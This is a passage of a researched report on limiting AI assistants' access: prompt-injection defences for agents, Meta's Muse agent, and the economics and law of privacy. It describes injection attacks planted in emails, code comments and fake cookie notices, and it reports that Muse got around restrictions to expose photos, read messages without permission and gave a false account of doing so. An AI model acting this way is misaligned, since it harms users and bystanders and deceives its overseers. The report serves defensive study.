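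Xu and colleagues also designed a simpler system, CapLite, in which the model proposes a list of actions and fixed rules allow or block each one. An email can go only to an address the user has stated or confirmed. No attack succeeded, and the models completed 28.1 per cent of tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL. In the dental errand, the clinic's address would appear only in a message, so CapLite would have to ask the user to confirm it. Nobody answered such questions in the test, which accounts for 8 to 12 per cent of CapLite's failures. With a real user to answer them, it would probably complete somewhat more tasks.

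### Tokens and waiting

With GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant on the median AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In Xu and colleagues' tests, CaMeL averaged 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 without a defence. Part of the difference came from broken programs, which the models could try to repair up to ten times. CapLite used 17,100 tokens, fewer than the undefended assistant.

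Kolluri and colleagues estimated the cost of running AgentDojo's office tasks, again with GPT-4o. A simple agent with labels cost about 1.0 cent per task, and FIDES cost 1.7 cents. The researchers' own system, Prudentia, which also plans around the policies, cost 3.9 cents. At ten such tasks a day, Prudentia would cost almost $9 a month more than the simple agent. Prudentia also needed about six exchanges with the model per task instead of three, so the user would wait longer. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs and expect they could fall considerably.

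CaMeL sometimes wastes work because it detects a forbidden step only when the program reaches it, after all the earlier steps have already run. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of the states it could pass through, then uses a tool called a model checker to search every path on the map for one that breaks a rule. If there is one, CaMeLoT describes it to the planner, which tries again.

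CaMeLoT can also check rules about a whole errand in advance, such as requiring an assistant that cancels a dental appointment to book another before it finishes. CaMeL has no natural way to enforce such a rule because it checks one call at a time. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops in the program, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Counting approvals

Failed tasks are only one measure of the burden of access limits, because approving requests also takes effort. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies made an unfair comparison by counting a task as failed if a policy blocked it, while letting the undefended assistant do anything, as if a person had approved every action without effort.

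They propose measuring autonomy, meaning how much an assistant can do without human approval while remaining secure. One measure is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks an assistant completes. Another is the task completion rate for a given number of approvals, k:

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals / all tasks

When k is 0, the assistant has to finish on its own.

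Most systems of this kind don't give the planner the policies, so it triggers them by accident. Prudentia gives the planner both the policies and the labels, so it can choose a route that needs no approval, or ask the user to vouch for a piece of data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For example, if a trustworthy email lists ten tasks, the user can vouch for the email and the assistant can do all ten. These are the results on AgentDojo with GPT-5.

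| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 52.0 | 72.3% |
| The same agent with labels and policies | 43.4% | 40.4 | 72.3% |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 41.3 | 78.9% |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 7.3 | 80.0% |

Prudentia, the assistant with strict limits, did as much alone as the first agent did with unlimited help. It therefore interrupts people less, contrary to the usual objection that strict limits lead to more interruptions.

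The first agent is a weak baseline, though, because it asks before every consequential action, while products such as Codex now let a model approve most of them. Compared with those products, Prudentia would save users few interruptions. Its advantage would be that a cleverly worded message can't get an action approved when a fixed rule forbids it.

The measure also assumes that people answer correctly. Vouching for a whole email is a bigger decision than approving one action, because the assistant will then trust everything in it, including an instruction in tiny white text. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even though the commands were plainly visible. Kolluri and colleagues also say that their system guards against attacks but not against a model's own mistakes, so a company may still want someone to check an important email before the assistant sends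 it.

### Separate permissions for separate agents

CapScope, the system for coding agents that forecasts permissions before any model has read the project's files, divides those permissions among several agents and does not track data. One agent can change the code, but the agent that runs the tests can't. A coordinating agent assigns the work, and ordinary software checks each call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

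*Authority Is Not a String* reports 300 test runs. Agents had to repair five small Python programs, each with malicious text in one of five places, such as a comment in the code or the output of a test. The text contained a request for something that could have been normal maintenance but wasn't needed for the repair, such as running one of the project's own utilities.

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Mean time |
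|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| A fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions barely helped because none of the requested actions looked forbidden. More surprisingly, limiting permissions to the task (third row) still let 33 attacks succeed, because the agent that read the malicious text had every permission that any of the agents needed. Dividing the permissions among the agents reduced this to three without losing any repairs. All three came through a file of instructions that coding agents load automatically.

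Of CapScope's seven failed repairs, only two failed because the forecast left out a necessary permission. In two others, the testing agent found the right correction, but the system didn't pass it to an agent that could make it. The remaining three had working code when they ran out of time.

The delay is a more serious drawback. CapScope's mean time was more than twice that of the agents with no limits, though five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised its mean above its median of 208 seconds. Some of the delay came from the model retrying the malicious action, which it proposed in 34 runs and tried more than once in 27 of them. A person watching could have stopped it after the first attempt. The tests used only one model, Qwen3.5-Flash, and five small programs, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

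Dividing permissions should work for mailboxes too. One agent could search the mail but not send anything, and another could write to the clinic but not read the mail. The forecast would be harder to copy, because CapScope bases it on the request and the project's file names, which were assumed to be safe in its tests. The nearest equivalents in a mailbox are subject lines and senders' names, which strangers write. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a user can't recall a sent email the way a developer can discard a bad repair.

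CapScope also doesn't keep information confidential, because an agent allowed to read one file and write to another can copy a secret from the first to the second. This is the main danger in a mailbox, so a mail assistant would also need something like CaMeL's labels.

Those labels have to stay attached when one agent passes information to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to message Julie on Slack with a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and included the email in its plan. To fix this, the researchers proposed Multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data separately and keeps the labels attached. None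 of the attacks succeeded against it, but GPT-5.5's task success rate fell by a further seven points, to 66 per cent.

Memories need their labels too, or a later plan may treat a stranger's false address as something the user said.

### Tasks that depend on what a message says

Most of the tasks that fail under CaMeL do so because it plans the steps before reading the data. An ordinary assistant can change its plan after reading a message, but CaMeL can follow only the steps and branches that its planner wrote in advance.

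Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right steps depend on information the assistant finds along the way. This was true of 5 per cent of the office tasks (email, calendars and files), 10 per cent of the travel tasks, and about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which is almost exactly what an attacker would want it to do. FIDES deliberately blocks most of these tasks.

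The 5 per cent figure is encouraging for mailbox assistants, but researchers wrote those tasks, and requests like "deal with this email" may be more common among real users than in the benchmark.

FIDES can handle some of these requests by limiting how much information reaches the planner. Suppose a user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The reader returns only yes or no to the planner, and one bit is too little to carry an instruction. The reader then extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar without passing through the planner.

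A request to "sort out the dentist" could work the same way if the reader had to choose between confirming, moving and cancelling the appointment. The stranger couldn't add a fourth option but could influence the choice, for example with a forged message that the clinic has closed. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They demonstrated it by putting fake cookie notices inside advertisements, so that an agent trying to dismiss a notice would click on the advertisement.

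Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents can't know in advance what will appear, so the planner has to prepare for many possibilities. The planner's programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, leading models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance when run in this system, though some small models improved.

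Policies are also harder to write for assistants that operate a screen. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a given point might sign in, delete something or open a malicious site. This is a serious problem for assistants that work through websites, as OpenAI's dots now can. It may also help explain why Chrome, whose critic draws on CaMeL, still lets its planner read web pages.

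### Who writes the policies

A policy can also permit an action that the user wouldn't want. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked FIDES to change a bank password if there was a suspicious transaction. The model saw a large payment, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. It had used only trusted information, so no policy blocked the change. The decision might have been right, but there was no way to tell from the labels.

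The software that tracks labels can have flaws. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some indirect influences. Suppose a program uses an old address unless an email announces a new one. If no email does, the old address keeps its trusted label even though the contents of the mailbox determined the choice. This flaw can be repaired, but it means the strong guarantees apply more to the design than to the existing code.

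Someone also has to decide what the labels and policies should be. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues wrote software around each tool to label its results. They counted a message's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, even though people may have shared it more widely. CaMeL's planner needs an exact description of what every tool returns, because it writes the code that handles the results before seeing any. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest job that a developer does once for each set of tools. It would be more work for a company whose users can connect hundreds of apps.

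CapLite automates some of the work. It infers from a tool's name and description whether the tool only reads or also changes something, and blocks any tool it can't classify. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) label tools and databases in advance and write general rules about which may pass data to which. They report that no attack in their tests succeeded and that their system completed as many tasks as an unprotected one. That is much better than CaMeL's record and suggests that strong limits need not greatly reduce the number of tasks completed, at least where a developer knows all the tools beforehand.

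None of these systems restrains the company that runs the assistant. Costa and colleagues assume that the models, the tools and the user are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only some of the data. Everything the reader sees still passes through the provider's computers, where the provider could store it, train on it or use it to choose advertisements without making a tool call. A company could require permission to save a memory and forbid saving anything from a relative's email about an illness, but it would be writing the rule and enforcing it against itself.

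Running the models on the user's device would be a stronger protection, but at present the models small enough to run there have the most trouble writing CaMeL's programs.

### Reading widely without sending widely

Information-flow control makes it much less necessary to restrict what an assistant can read in order to prevent data theft. The assistant can search the whole mailbox if the labels reliably stop its contents from going to the wrong place. This would preserve most of what supporters of broad access value and give supporters of least privilege firm limits on actions. They would then disagree mainly about privacy and about tasks where the contents of a message have to determine the assistant's next step.

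In one of Kolluri and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from a recent email. Prudentia read the calendar entries and the email without asking for approval, even though any of them could have contained an attack, because it only had to show the user an answer. Once it had read the untrusted text, its policies would have required approval before it changed anything.

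Google's restaurant example would mostly work under the same rules. The limits would apply only when the assistant searched the web, because a search for restaurants near the hotel reveals where the user is staying. A policy could let the search include the hotel's name but nothing from the chats.

Some proactive help is possible too. If a user asks an assistant to watch for price drops, the planner can use that request to write a plan that goes through the receipts, checks each price and asks the user before claiming a refund. If the user only asks the assistant to find ways to help, the planner can plan almost nothing until it has read the mail.

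Broad read access still carries some risk when the assistant only answers questions. In the password example, the mailbox contained a second email about resetting the same password, from an aol.com address that appeared unrelated to the company. Prudentia used the correct email. FIDES failed a version of this task because its planner couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Restricting what an assistant can send would not stop it from showing its user a fraudulent link, and the user may be more likely to click the link because the assistant chose it.

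## Do companies and customers choose narrower access?

An assistant with strict limits on access tends to cost more to run than one without them, and it sometimes fails at tasks a less restricted one would finish. A company will accept these drawbacks if customers prefer the result, or if somebody with power over the company insists. Supporters of broad access can reply that customers have already chosen it. Since September 2026 their best example has been Muse, the personal agent from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

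### Meta's Muse

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. Paul reported for Reuters that it can connect to a person's apps for email, calendars, payments, health, shopping and the smart home. The basic version is free, and heavier users pay $20 or $100 a month. Each Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, so it can keep working after the user closes the app.

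Meta sold Muse as a careful product. In its announcement, Meta (2026) explained that users choose which apps to connect and whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. A separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything that leaves the virtual machine, and it asks the user when it needs permission. Sheasha (2026) writes in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta assumed the agent may be under attack and tried to limit the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder gave much the same reason for least privilege. But Muse's limits mostly apply to what leaves the machine, and a user who connects a mailbox for reading still gives Muse access to every message in it.

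Some of Meta's staff doubted that Muse was ready. The company had postponed the release in April to make Muse more secure, and Vishal Shah, its vice-president of AI products, told Paul that the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar". Employees were still posting about failures in the week of the launch. In one case, somebody asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and it got around its restrictions and exposed personal iCloud photos. Another employee found Muse so useful on a three-week honeymoon that it became "the third participant". Meta did not answer Paul's questions about the incidents.

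Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reported that engineers spent the weeks around the launch fixing serious security flaws. Koebler quoted a source at Meta who said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable, but noted that such a rush is not unusual before a big release. Meta replied that it was proud of its work on safety.

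Meta postponed one important protection until after it launched Muse, its personal AI agent. A version called Confidential VM, which Meta promised for later in 2026, would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. It was not available when TIME wrote about Muse on 6 October, and Meta does not appear to have announced its release by early December. David Singleton, a Meta vice-president, said in September that Meta could technically look at users' Muse data but that company policy barred it from doing so. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta can use people's queries by default, though they can turn this off.

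Meta already had some of the expertise. Its *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) described a sealed part of its cloud that could summarise a user's unread messages without letting Meta read them. Sealing off one summary is much easier than sealing off a computer that runs for months, so there may have been good technical reasons for the delay, but Meta could still have waited. Confidential VM will limit what Meta can see but not what Muse reads or does, so it would not have kept the iCloud photos private from a badly behaved agent.

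### Messages, bank balances and profiles

Two weeks after the launch, Jason Aten, a writer for the magazine *Inc*, was messaging a podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse sent a notification suggesting that the conversation would make a good column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* reports that Aten had never allowed Muse to read his messages and remembered explicitly refusing. When Aten asked what had happened, Muse gave a false account.

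Meta's employees had similar surprises. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reports that Muse reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, the encrypted messaging service. A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. If Muse saw the message that way, it read the text after it had arrived, without breaking Signal's encryption. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, had warned that an assistant could do this.

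Another employee, who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides, received two bank balances that were not his. He feared that they belonged to another user. Muse may instead have invented them, since other employees complained of made-up information about purchases. Stronger separation between accounts would prevent leaks between users but not invented balances, and it is unclear from Reuters' account which occurred here.

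TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) reports that Muse's internal instructions, which users can open in a file browser, direct it to keep pages about the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, and to update them every hour. The pages record how people met, what they have argued about and the "tensions and alliances" in a social group. Many of these people do not use Muse. Meta did not dispute the findings. It said that Muse remembers what matters to its users, including what they choose to share about others, and that users can tell it to forget things. It also said that neither its advertising system nor other people's agents receive the data, although Meta collects lessons from users' interactions, with identifying details removed, to improve the product.

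In its answer, Meta treats the user as the person with the right to decide. That is reasonable for the user's own diary, but a brother-in-law whose quarrels appear on one of these pages cannot change the settings, because he has no Muse account.

On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation into Meta's Muse AI agent. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that his office demanded documents on how Meta uses Muse data, on the profiles and on children's use of Muse, and gave Meta 30 days, until late December, to respond. The states have not yet accused Meta of breaking the law.

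### What ten million accounts can measure

On 21 October, six weeks after Muse launched, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. This is strong evidence that people will try a free agent with wide access, even from a company with Meta's history on privacy.

Sign-ups are much weaker evidence that people want the wide access. Someone can open an account, ask for a dinner recipe and never connect a mailbox. TIME, writing two weeks before Zuckerberg's announcement, counted more than 5 million downloads but 4 million users. Users also couldn't choose a narrower Muse with the same features at the same price, because Meta didn't sell one. Reuters didn't publish the posts about bank balances and Signal until November, so most of these users joined without knowing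 about them.

Meta has a better figure. People who connect an email account to Muse choose whether it can only read their email or also send it, so Meta knows how many picked the narrower option. An experiment would be better still. Meta could turn notification access off by default for half of its new users, then measure how many turned it on and whether those who left it off stopped using Muse sooner. If they stayed just as long, the current default would be benefiting Meta more than its users.

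Meta put limits on access at the centre of its marketing for the launch, which is one sign that customers care about them. *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, from the American privacy group EPIC, warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest a duty to act in the user's interest. People who chose Muse because Meta called it private were relying on a promise that few of them could check.

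### The price of a promise nobody can check

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. The argument applies directly to assistants. Suppose an assistant with narrow access is worth $3 a month more to a customer than one with broad access, and costs the company $1 a month more to provide. If customers can see the difference, the company can charge an extra $2 a month and both gain.

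Now suppose customers can't tell whether a company really provides narrow access, and only a share q of the companies that advertise it do. A customer will pay at most 3q extra for the claim, so an honest company earns 3q − 1 per customer and a dishonest one earns 3q. When half of the claims are true, the honest company earns $0.50 and the dishonest one $1.50. Because dishonest companies always earn a dollar more, companies gradually switch to making false claims, and q falls. Once fewer than a third of the claims are true, honest companies lose money on every customer and stop offering the feature, even though customers would have paid for it.

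An independent audit changes the result, and so does a penalty if a dishonest company expects to lose more than $1 per customer each month in fines or lost business. Some evidence suggests that people pay for privacy once they can see what they are getting. In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (Tsai, Egelman and colleagues, 2011), participants used their own money to buy goods through a search engine that displayed privacy ratings. They paid about 60 cents more, on purchases of around $15, to buy from shops with better ratings.

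Audits do less to protect bystanders. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (2017), Athey, Catalini and Tucker found that MIT students became much more willing to hand over their friends' email addresses when offered pizza. A customer may pay to protect their own mailbox but be unwilling to pay anything to protect the people who write to it.

### Apple's private cloud

Apple has gone furthest towards letting outsiders check its privacy promises. Its AI features run on the user's phone or computer when they can. When a request needs a bigger model, the device sends the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute, a system Apple introduced in 2024. Its servers delete the data after processing the request, and Apple designed them so that even its own engineers can't see the data during processing. Apple publishes the server software so researchers can examine it, and devices send data only to servers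 running the published software.

Apple's approach lets the company see and keep less than Muse does, but the assistant doesn't necessarily read less. Apple's plans for a more personal Siri included searching a user's messages, mail and photos for whatever might help, much as Gemini does. If a malicious email deceived such an assistant, encryption in the cloud would not stop the assistant from replying.

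It is also hard to say whether the design sells. Apple includes the features in the price of its devices, and people buy iPhones for many other reasons, such as the camera and battery. In March 2025 Apple postponed the personal version of Siri, so for a long time customers who wanted an assistant with wide access had to look elsewhere. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini and would continue to run on Apple's devices and in its private cloud. A company can apparently buy a leading model without giving up private processing, so the need for such a model is no longer a reason not to offer it.

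OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how many people use ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which cuts most of the routes by which data could leave. Low use would be hard to interpret anyway. The Internet Society argued that low use of an optional Meta encryption feature was weak evidence of whether people valued encryption, because they had to turn it on for every chat and many had never heard of it. Someone might also reject Lockdown Mode because it disables so much, but still prefer an assistant that can write only to the dentist.

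### What businesses ask for

There is clearer evidence of demand for narrower access among businesses. When companies began installing Microsoft 365 Copilot, many found that their old file permissions were far too loose. Employees might always have been able to open a spreadsheet of salaries, for example, but nobody noticed until Copilot made it easy to find. In a 2024 survey of 132 IT leaders by the research company Gartner, about 40 per cent said that worries about such oversharing had delayed their use of Copilot by at least three months.

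Microsoft responded with controls such as Restricted SharePoint Search, which lets an administrator limit Copilot's company-wide searches to up to 100 approved sites. Microsoft offers it as a temporary measure while a company tidies its permissions, and warns that Copilot's answers may suffer because it has less to draw on. Microsoft also included tools for finding overshared files in the price of a Copilot licence. It probably would not have done so without an extra charge unless it was losing sales for lack of them, which suggests that narrower access helped sell Copilot.

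The US House of Representatives is an example of a large buyer's bargaining power. In March 2024 it barred staff from using Copilot because of the risk that House data would reach cloud services it had not approved. In September 2025 its leaders announced that staff would get Copilot with stronger legal and data protections. An individual lacks that leverage and must either accept ChatGPT's terms for connecting Gmail or do without the connection.

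The difference is partly that a security review costs a company much less per user than it costs an individual. If a proper review of an assistant costs $40,000, a company with 10,000 employees pays $4 for each of them. For one person with one mailbox, $40,000 is far too much to pay, even if the risk to each mailbox is the same. A company also has more reason to check, because clients and regulators will blame it for a leak and it expects to pay for much of the harm itself.

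| | A person choosing an assistant | A company choosing one |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a security review | Far more than the assistant is worth | A few dollars per employee |
| Terms | Take them or leave them | Often negotiable |
| Who sets the permissions | The user, usually once, at sign-up | An administrator, for each app and often each action |
| Who bears a leak | The user and their correspondents | The company, its clients and its staff |

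The last row is a reason not to expect too much from business demand. A company narrows access to protect its own secrets, and it may not mind an assistant reading everything its employees write. It also usually sets limits by a person's role, not by the task. An accountant's assistant can't open the engineers' files, but it can still use every invoice the accountant can see while answering an email about lunch. EchoLeak, the flaw in Copilot that one email could trigger, worked within that kind of boundary.

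Controls built for business customers may reach consumers later, because companies have already paid the main expense of writing the software. OpenAI already lets administrators permit an app but block particular actions in it, so it could offer individuals the same control. It is unclear whether they would find it or use it.

### Google's rules for other companies' apps

Google imposes a form of least privilege on outside developers who want access to Gmail. Under its policy, they should request only the permissions their current features need, not extra data that might be useful for features they haven't built. Since Google tightened its rules in 2018, apps that seek the most sensitive Gmail permissions must pass a review. If they store the data on their own servers or send it through them, they also need a security assessment from an outside company, which Google said at the time might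 cost $15,000 to $75,000. These developers may not use the data for advertising, train general-purpose AI models on it, or let employees read it freely.

An app that breaks these rules can lose its access, but the rules can't limit access more narrowly than the scopes do. An assistant that sends replies and files messages needs gmail.modify, which gives access to the whole mailbox. Google's review therefore checks whether an app needs to read mail at all, but largely lets the developer decide how much mail it reads.

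Gemini accesses Gmail internally and doesn't go through this process. Google has chosen to adopt some similar limits for it, such as not training its models directly on inboxes. But the responses Google does train on may quote an email, and an outside developer who trained a general model on the same excerpt would risk breaking the policy. The ban on collecting data for future needs is also hard to reconcile with the "continuous stream of context" that Google's engineers hope to give Gemini. So far, Google only partly meets the test suggested earlier, of holding its own assistant to the limits it sets for rivals.

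The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires a company as large as Google to get a user's consent before it combines personal data from a service such as Search or YouTube with data from its other services. This requirement is weaker than minimum access, because the rule doesn't limit how much Gemini reads once the user agrees.

### Data minimisation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation comes closest to making least privilege a legal requirement. Article 5 requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Article 25 requires companies' default settings to respect this limit. Fines for serious violations can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover.

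Necessity is hard to judge because it depends on the purpose. An assistant doesn't need bank statements to confirm a dental appointment, but nearly any document might be necessary if the purpose is to help someone with everything in their life. The regulation requires purposes to be specific, so a regulator could reject the broader one, but a company would answer that the user asked for help with everything.

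The EU's highest court has read the data minimisation principle strictly in two recent cases. In October 2024 it ruled, in a case brought by the campaigner Max Schrems, that Meta could not use all the personal data it held to target advertising without limits on time or type of data. In January 2025 it ruled that SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets, did not need to make customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" to sell them a ticket, because it could address everyone in neutral terms.

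The railway case is relevant to assistants because the court asked whether a workable and less intrusive alternative existed. If a system that reads one message can do an errand as well as one that reads the whole mailbox, the wider access is harder to call necessary. Research on task-scoped access could therefore have a legal effect before any company sells a product based on it. The effect would be smaller for proactive help, where narrower designs do worse.

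Regulators have not yet taken the principle that far. Italy's data protection authority, the most active on chatbots in 2025, blocked the Chinese assistant DeepSeek in January and fined Luka, the maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million that spring, but neither decision determined how much of a mailbox an assistant may read. The DeepSeek order largely concerned what the company had disclosed, and the Replika case mainly concerned the company's legal basis for using data, what it told users and its failure to keep children out.

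Under Article 14, bystanders generally have their own right to be told when a company obtains their data from someone else. The exceptions include one for disproportionate effort, which a company with millions of users would surely invoke. If Meta brought Muse's profiles to Europe unchanged, they would be a good test of how broadly that exception applies.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but a Maryland law that took effect in October 2025 limits companies to collecting personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer has requested. The word "requested" brings the law unusually close to task-scoped access. As with the European rule, its effect will depend on whether a court treats the request as the dental errand or as the assistant itself.

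### Liability and insurance

In the simple model given earlier, a company that pays for more of the harm chooses narrower access. The law can make companies pay a larger share after harm occurs, without prescribing how they design assistants.

The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The damage can include destroyed or corrupted personal files. If a commercial assistant deleted a user's email, as OpenClaw deleted Summer Yue's, its maker might therefore be liable, and could not exclude that liability in its terms. But a loss of privacy does not count as damage by itself. Someone whose assistant sent their bank statements to a stranger would have to claim under data protection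 law instead, and prove the harm they suffered. The new rules therefore give companies more reason to limit what an assistant can delete than what it can read.

Insurers could, in principle, do more to encourage narrower access. If they based premiums on the largest possible loss, they would charge more for each extra permission, and a company could save money by removing permissions it rarely used. Insurers already do something similar when they ask a business about its backups and passwords. So far, many seem more inclined to avoid covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI claims from general liability cover. Some newer firms do offer AI cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, insures businesses' AI agents using a published standard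 against which auditors can test them.

This kind of insurance is hard to price because there are few known victims. With few claims to study, an insurer can't say whether an assistant that reads 60,000 messages is twice or fifty times as risky as one that reads 600. Consumers get cover only for what is easy to price. For example, Muse's purchases through the payment service Link are protected against lost or damaged goods, but the protection doesn't cover a leaked message.

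### What happened on phones

Phone makers faced much the same problem with apps, and their experience suggests which remedies work. Early Android phones listed an app's permissions before installation and let the user decide whether to install it. Felt, Ha and colleagues found in *Android Permissions* (2012) that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3 per cent of survey respondents correctly answered every question about what the permissions meant.

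Google later moved permission requests to the moment an app first needed something, such as the camera. This gives people more context, but they still have to judge each request. Google had more success when it put pressure on developers, which didn't require users to read anything. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes an automatic warning that developers received when their app requested a permission that few similar apps did. Developers removed a permission from 59 per cent of the apps that triggered the warning.

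An outright rule had an even larger effect. In 2018 Google announced that apps in its store could read text messages and call logs only if their main function required it. It later reported that the number of apps with that access had fallen by 98 per cent. Most of the developers had presumably believed their apps needed the access, but most of the apps survived without it.

Since April 2021, Apple has required apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. An app gets no advertising identifier unless the person agrees. Many people declined, and Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, which suggests how much the earlier, broader default had been worth.

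| Measure | Who had to act | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| List of permissions before installation | Every user | 17% of participants looked at it |
| Warning about unusual permissions | The developer | 59% of warned apps dropped one |
| Ban on unneeded access to texts and call logs | The app store | 98% fewer apps with access |
| Tracking only with consent | The user, with refusal as the default | About $10 billion in lost revenue, by Meta's estimate |

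The figures measure different things, so they don't give an exact ranking of the four measures. The tracking rule also didn't stop all tracking. In *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022), Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the rule took effect. Most still contained about as much tracking software, and some could still recognise users by combining other details. Competition authorities objected to the rule as well. France fined Apple €150 million in March 2025, accepting the rule's aim but objecting that Apple applied it in a way that made outside publishers ask for consent twice.

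An assistant may still rely in September on a permission that a user granted in March. Android partly solves this problem for phone apps, because since 2020 it has been able to withdraw sensitive permissions from an app that its owner hasn't opened for several months. Gmail could do the same for a connected assistant. But an agent that works in the background is never really unused, so Gmail would have to count the time since the user last asked for something that needed the mailbox.

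These measures worked because the company that made the rule controlled apps' only means of access, and it lost little by imposing the rule on thousands of them. But a company that controls access for assistants often sells one itself. Google controls whether Meta's Muse can read the notifications on an Android phone. It could require Meta to leave that permission off until the user asks for it, but this would almost certainly lead someone to ask what its own assistant, Gemini, reads on the same phone.
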